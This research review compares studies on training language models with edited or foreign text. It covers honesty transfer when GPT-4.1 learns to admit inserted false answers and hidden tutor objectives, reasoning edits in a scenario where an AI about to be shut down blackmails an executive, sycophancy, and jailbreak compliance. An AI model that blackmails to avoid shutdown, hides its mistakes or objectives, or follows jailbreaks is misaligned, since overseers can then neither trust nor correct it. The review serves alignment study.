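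In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li varied only the source of the false answer. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and kept the questions it answered correctly 40 to 80% of the time. They then built one training set from wrong options the model never chose and another from the model's own mistakes on the same questions. Each set had a multiple-choice version with 594 questions and a free-form version with 488. They trained on each version for three epochs with identical settings.

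They then put a right or wrong answer into the model's turn and asked the model whether that answer was true. The system prompt told the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. A separate test used factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before training.

| Measure | Untrained GPT-4.1 | Trained on its own errors | Trained on foreign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under pressure to conceal (points) | About 5 | 5 | 48 |
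| Factual errors | About 0% or 9% | 11% | 48% |

Training on foreign errors also worked better in a more distant test, where the model acted as a tutor with a hidden objective. The model trained on them scored close to the maximum for admitting the objective when asked directly, and was the only one that reliably revealed it in response to open-ended questions.

The post gives two error rates for the untrained model, essentially 0% in the introduction and 9% in the results. The 0% may reflect the choice of test questions, which were all ones the model had answered correctly, and the 9% may come from asking it those questions again. Depending on the baseline, training on the model's own errors added 11 or 2 percentage points to the error rate, and training on foreign errors added 48 or 39.

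The 48% is probably not forgetting in the earlier sense. Half the training dialogues contain a false answer, so a model that has learned them well should answer falsely about half the time. The model from *Spilling the Beans* gave false answers to 39% of new questions but reported on its answers with 96% accuracy. It also showed no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks when prompted to reason step by step.

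The 43-point gap in discrimination is probably not sampling noise. If each of the 100 test questions appeared once, half with a wrong answer, the gap is at least three standard errors. But that calculation doesn't include variation between training runs, and nearly all the results come from one random seed and one closed model. In addition, the factual test used the free-form models, while at least some of the honesty results apparently come from the multiple-choice ones, so the benefit and the drawback may not occur in the same model.

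The difference between the models could also reflect weaker obedience to system prompts rather than greater honesty, because it appeared only under the strongest instruction to conceal. Without a system prompt, every model readily admitted inserted errors, including the untrained one. In *Spilling the Beans*, self-report training reduced compliance with system instructions from 72% to 61% when a user asked for the opposite, and training on the false answers caused the drop. An 11-point drop seems too small to explain the whole difference, but Chaurasia and colleagues don't report this measure for their own models.

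### What the belief test says about sampling frequency

If rarity under the policy explains why foreign errors work better, a model's rare mistakes should work better than its frequent ones. Chaurasia and colleagues built two more training sets, matched for question difficulty, from the model's own mistakes. The model's average belief in the wrong answers, measured by how often it gave them, was 0.13 in one set and 0.65 in the other. Models trained on the two sets did about equally badly on the hidden-objective test, and both scored far below the model trained on foreign errors.

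Sampling frequency therefore failed to predict transfer over a fivefold range. Likelihood may still predict it over a wider range, because the test didn't include very unlikely answers. Lowering the frequency from 0.65 to 0.13 raises the answer's NLL by about 1.6 nats, while lowering it from 0.13 to 0.001 would add another 4.9. Ten samples are also too few to identify very unlikely answers. An answer with a true frequency of 0.13 is missing from ten samples a quarter of the time, so some of the "never chosen" answers may be no rarer than the weakly held ones. Scoring the answers under an open model would put them all on one scale.

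The 0.65 figure is puzzling because GPT-4.1 was right at least 40% of the time on the main training questions, which leaves at most 0.60 for any wrong answer. The belief test must have used other questions or another definition of belief. Chaurasia and colleagues call the test exploratory, with a small sample and a single evaluation.

They also tested whether training on the model's own errors merely taught it to reject its own answers. Both models rejected foreign wrong answers 89% of the time. The model trained on its own errors rejected its own wrong answers more often than the other did (47% compared with 27%), yet its honesty transferred less. So neither a tendency to reject its own answers nor a failure to recognise foreign errors explains the results.

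### The answer and the report may need different distances

*Spilling the Beans* concludes that models must admit "on-policy" mistakes, which appears to contradict these results mostly because it defines the term differently. It calls a mistake on-policy if training or a prompt makes the model produce it, whereas Chaurasia and colleagues use the term for mistakes the model made before training.

| Training data | False answer normal for the policy before training? | Model trained to write it? | Transfer of honesty |
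|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | No | Yes | Near-maximum detection |
| Original recipe, admissions only | No | No | Much weaker; no details of objectives revealed |
| Admissions only, with a system prompt asking for a false answer | No, except under that prompt | No | Partly restored |
| Foreign errors (Chaurasia and colleagues) | No | Apparently yes | Near-maximum detection |
| Own errors (Chaurasia and colleagues) | Yes | Apparently yes | Much weaker |

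The model apparently trained on the false answers, since its 48% error rate would be hard to explain otherwise. If so, the studies' results are consistent, with honesty transferring best when the model learned to write an answer it would not normally give and then admit that the answer was false.

*Spilling the Beans* suggests a reason. GPT-4.1 already judged nearly all inserted answers correctly, so it had little to learn from training on admissions alone. Training only on the first turn reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72% (chance is 50%). Learning to answer falsely therefore makes honest admissions less likely, which the second half of the training can then correct. If so, the NLL of an admission before training would underestimate its effect, because the admission becomes less probable during training.

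Transfer seems to be stronger when the answer is improbable but weaker when the report is. In another experiment, the dialogues used hard questions on which GPT-4.1 repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. There was little transfer when the reports were true but contradicted the model's belief, and much of it returned when the reports matched that belief but were false. Reversing a random 10% of the reports in the original data also weakened transfer. An average NLL over the whole dialogue would combine the apparently opposite effects of an improbable answer and an improbable report.

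System prompts complicate this pattern. One prompt told the model to admit factual errors, which presumably made the admissions more probable, but adding it to the training data eliminated disclosure of details on two of four tasks. A prompt describing a generally honest character should also make admissions more probable, yet it increased disclosure on two tasks. Nobody measured the likelihoods, so these results aren't a direct test, but they suggest that the target text's score isn't enough to predict how training on it generalises.

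### Edited and resampled reasoning

The effect of an edited history can also be measured without training. Macar and colleagues did this with four reasoning models playing an AI assistant that is about to be shut down and knows an executive's secret. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a similar thought at the five most influential points in the reasoning, then measured how often the model still chose blackmail. Sentences that the model had sampled at that point reduced blackmail by up to 100%, while sentences from elsewhere mostly had effects near zero. The results were similar when the insertion points were chosen at random.

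They also judged whether each insertion changed the text immediately after it. The table gives the share of insertions that the model simply ignored.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Sampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

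In the two decision-making scenarios, the models ignored foreign sentences at least about twice as often as resampled ones. In mathematics, they ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

In one check, Macar and colleagues gave an automated agent access to the model's log-probabilities and had it write the sentences to insert. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so the researchers conclude that fitting the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability.

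A language model's continuation depends only on the tokens before it, so a sentence's source can matter only through its wording. Sentences sampled from the model at that point may refer to the plan under discussion, while handwritten ones such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear almost anywhere. A generic sentence can be probable and still have little effect on what the model does next. The result is good evidence that likelihood alone does not predict influence, but it doesn't show that resampled text has any special property beyond its content.

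When the model ignores inserted text, its final decision is more consistent with its original run, but the trajectory can become less coherent. For example, if an editor adds a sentence of ethical doubt and the policy then continues as before, the finished text contains a concern that doesn't affect the action. Training on many such texts might teach the model to express concerns that don't affect what it does, but these experiments involved no training, so they can't show whether that happens.

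In another experiment, a model's behaviour changed without any conspicuous insertion. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from each question, followed the question with longer and longer parts of its trace, and sampled 100 continuations for each length. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the included part grew, usually with no sudden jump at any sentence.

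This resembles self-rewriting with a reference answer in the prompt. A local score might look normal, while a running total of log-ratios between the hinted and unhinted prompts could show the accumulated bias. Macar and colleagues computed neither measure. The model's reaction would not necessarily resolve the question either, because flagging a foreign passage and returning to its usual answer were largely separate behaviours.

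### Fresh and stale targets

Consistency training provides evidence from models that researchers did train. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contained an irrelevant cue. One kind of cue was a user's preference for a wrong answer. A model that adopts such preferences is called sycophantic.

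They compared these fresh targets with stale ones written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older, weaker model. The test used MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion inserted. Each cell gives results before training, after training on stale targets, and after training on fresh targets.

| Model | Chose the suggested wrong answer (%) | MMLU accuracy without a suggestion (%) | Estimated effect of the suggestion (points) |
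|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 / 38.2 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 52.8 / 61.6 | 38 / 22 / 26 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6 / 29.7 / 20.0 | 76.9 / 77.3 / 78.7 | 22 / 22 / 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9 / 36.0 / 26.0 | 65.9 / 65.3 / 66.0 | 27 / 24 / 15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2 / 27.0 / 20.5 | 81.4 / 79.7 / 82.3 | 26 / 20 / 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 / 18.6 / 10.8 | 90.3 / 66.4 / 89.1 | 11 / 7 / 7 |

The last column is not from the paper. It subtracts the rate at which the model would choose the suggested wrong option anyway, assuming that its ordinary errors are spread evenly over three wrong options. This estimate suggests that stale targets made Gemini look more sycophantic mainly by making it worse at the questions, since the suggestion itself had about the same effect after fresh and stale training. In the three middle rows, fresh targets still reduced the effect of the suggestion much more than stale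 targets did.

The second set of experiments concerned jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text that leads the model to comply. The stale targets came from the previous generation of the same model family. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, Gemma 3 4B complied with 3.9% of jailbreaks after training on stale targets and 33.7% after training on fresh ones. The order was reversed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied with 11.2% with stale targets and 2.9% with fresh ones.

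In each of the three models that Irpan and colleagues trained separately on fresh and stale targets, the version that resisted more jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Gemini answered 73.1% of one set of harmless requests after fresh training and 87.5% after stale training. Fresh and stale targets may therefore have differed mainly in how cautious they made each model. MMLU scores were lower after stale training in all three models, but by at most 1.6 points.

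Irpan and colleagues suggest that the previous generation may not have been outdated enough to cause much harm, and ask whether the damage depends on the source's ability, its style or something else. We can't tell from the experiments, because GPT-3.5-Turbo differed from the trained models in all these ways and no one reported the likelihood of its answers.

Fresh targets may also be far from the policy in the context where training uses them. For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped. A refusal after the wrapped request was therefore improbable, at least in many cases, and training was meant to make it more likely. A filter that removed improbable targets would have removed many of the refusals the model was supposed to learn, just as it would remove the edited sentence in the bug-fixing example.

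They also measured likelihood and behaviour in the same experiment. Besides training on answers, they trained Gemma 3 4B to make its internal activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the plain one, without using any answer text. This raised the share of questions on which it avoided the wrong suggestion from 62.1% to 73.3%, almost the same as with fresh targets (74.0%). However, it did not meaningfully lower the average NLL of the plain-prompt answers given the wrapped prompt. Training on fresh targets lowered that NLL but moved the activations further apart.

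Neither measure therefore tracked consistency across both methods. However, the NLL is an average over the whole answer, so changing the few tokens that state the choice could alter the behaviour while barely affecting the NLL.

A follow-up, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), tested output and activation methods on Gemma 3 27B. MMLU scores fell from 78.6% to between 74.3% and 77.5%, with the smallest drop from training on outputs. A reading of late turns in long conversations found no systematic incoherence. These checks can reveal obvious damage, but they don't relate the amount of damage to the training text's distance from the model's own distribution.

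### The missing correlation

No published study appears to have trained models on edited trajectories, scored the edits with a distance metric, and then correlated the scores with how consistently the models behaved. The self-report experiment comes nearest, but it compares sources of error instead of a range of measured distances. Macar and colleagues varied the source of an edit but did not train on it. Irpan and colleagues trained on text from different sources, but they did not score how likely the text was.

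*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting a model's behaviour from the training data before fine-tuning. For one unintended behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted a rate of 23.2%, and the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%, so it got the direction right but missed nearly two-thirds of the effect. Keyword and semantic filters predicted no change. On a 14-billion-parameter model, prediction took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. The method predicted how often a particular behaviour would appear, not whether the model would behave the same way across contexts.
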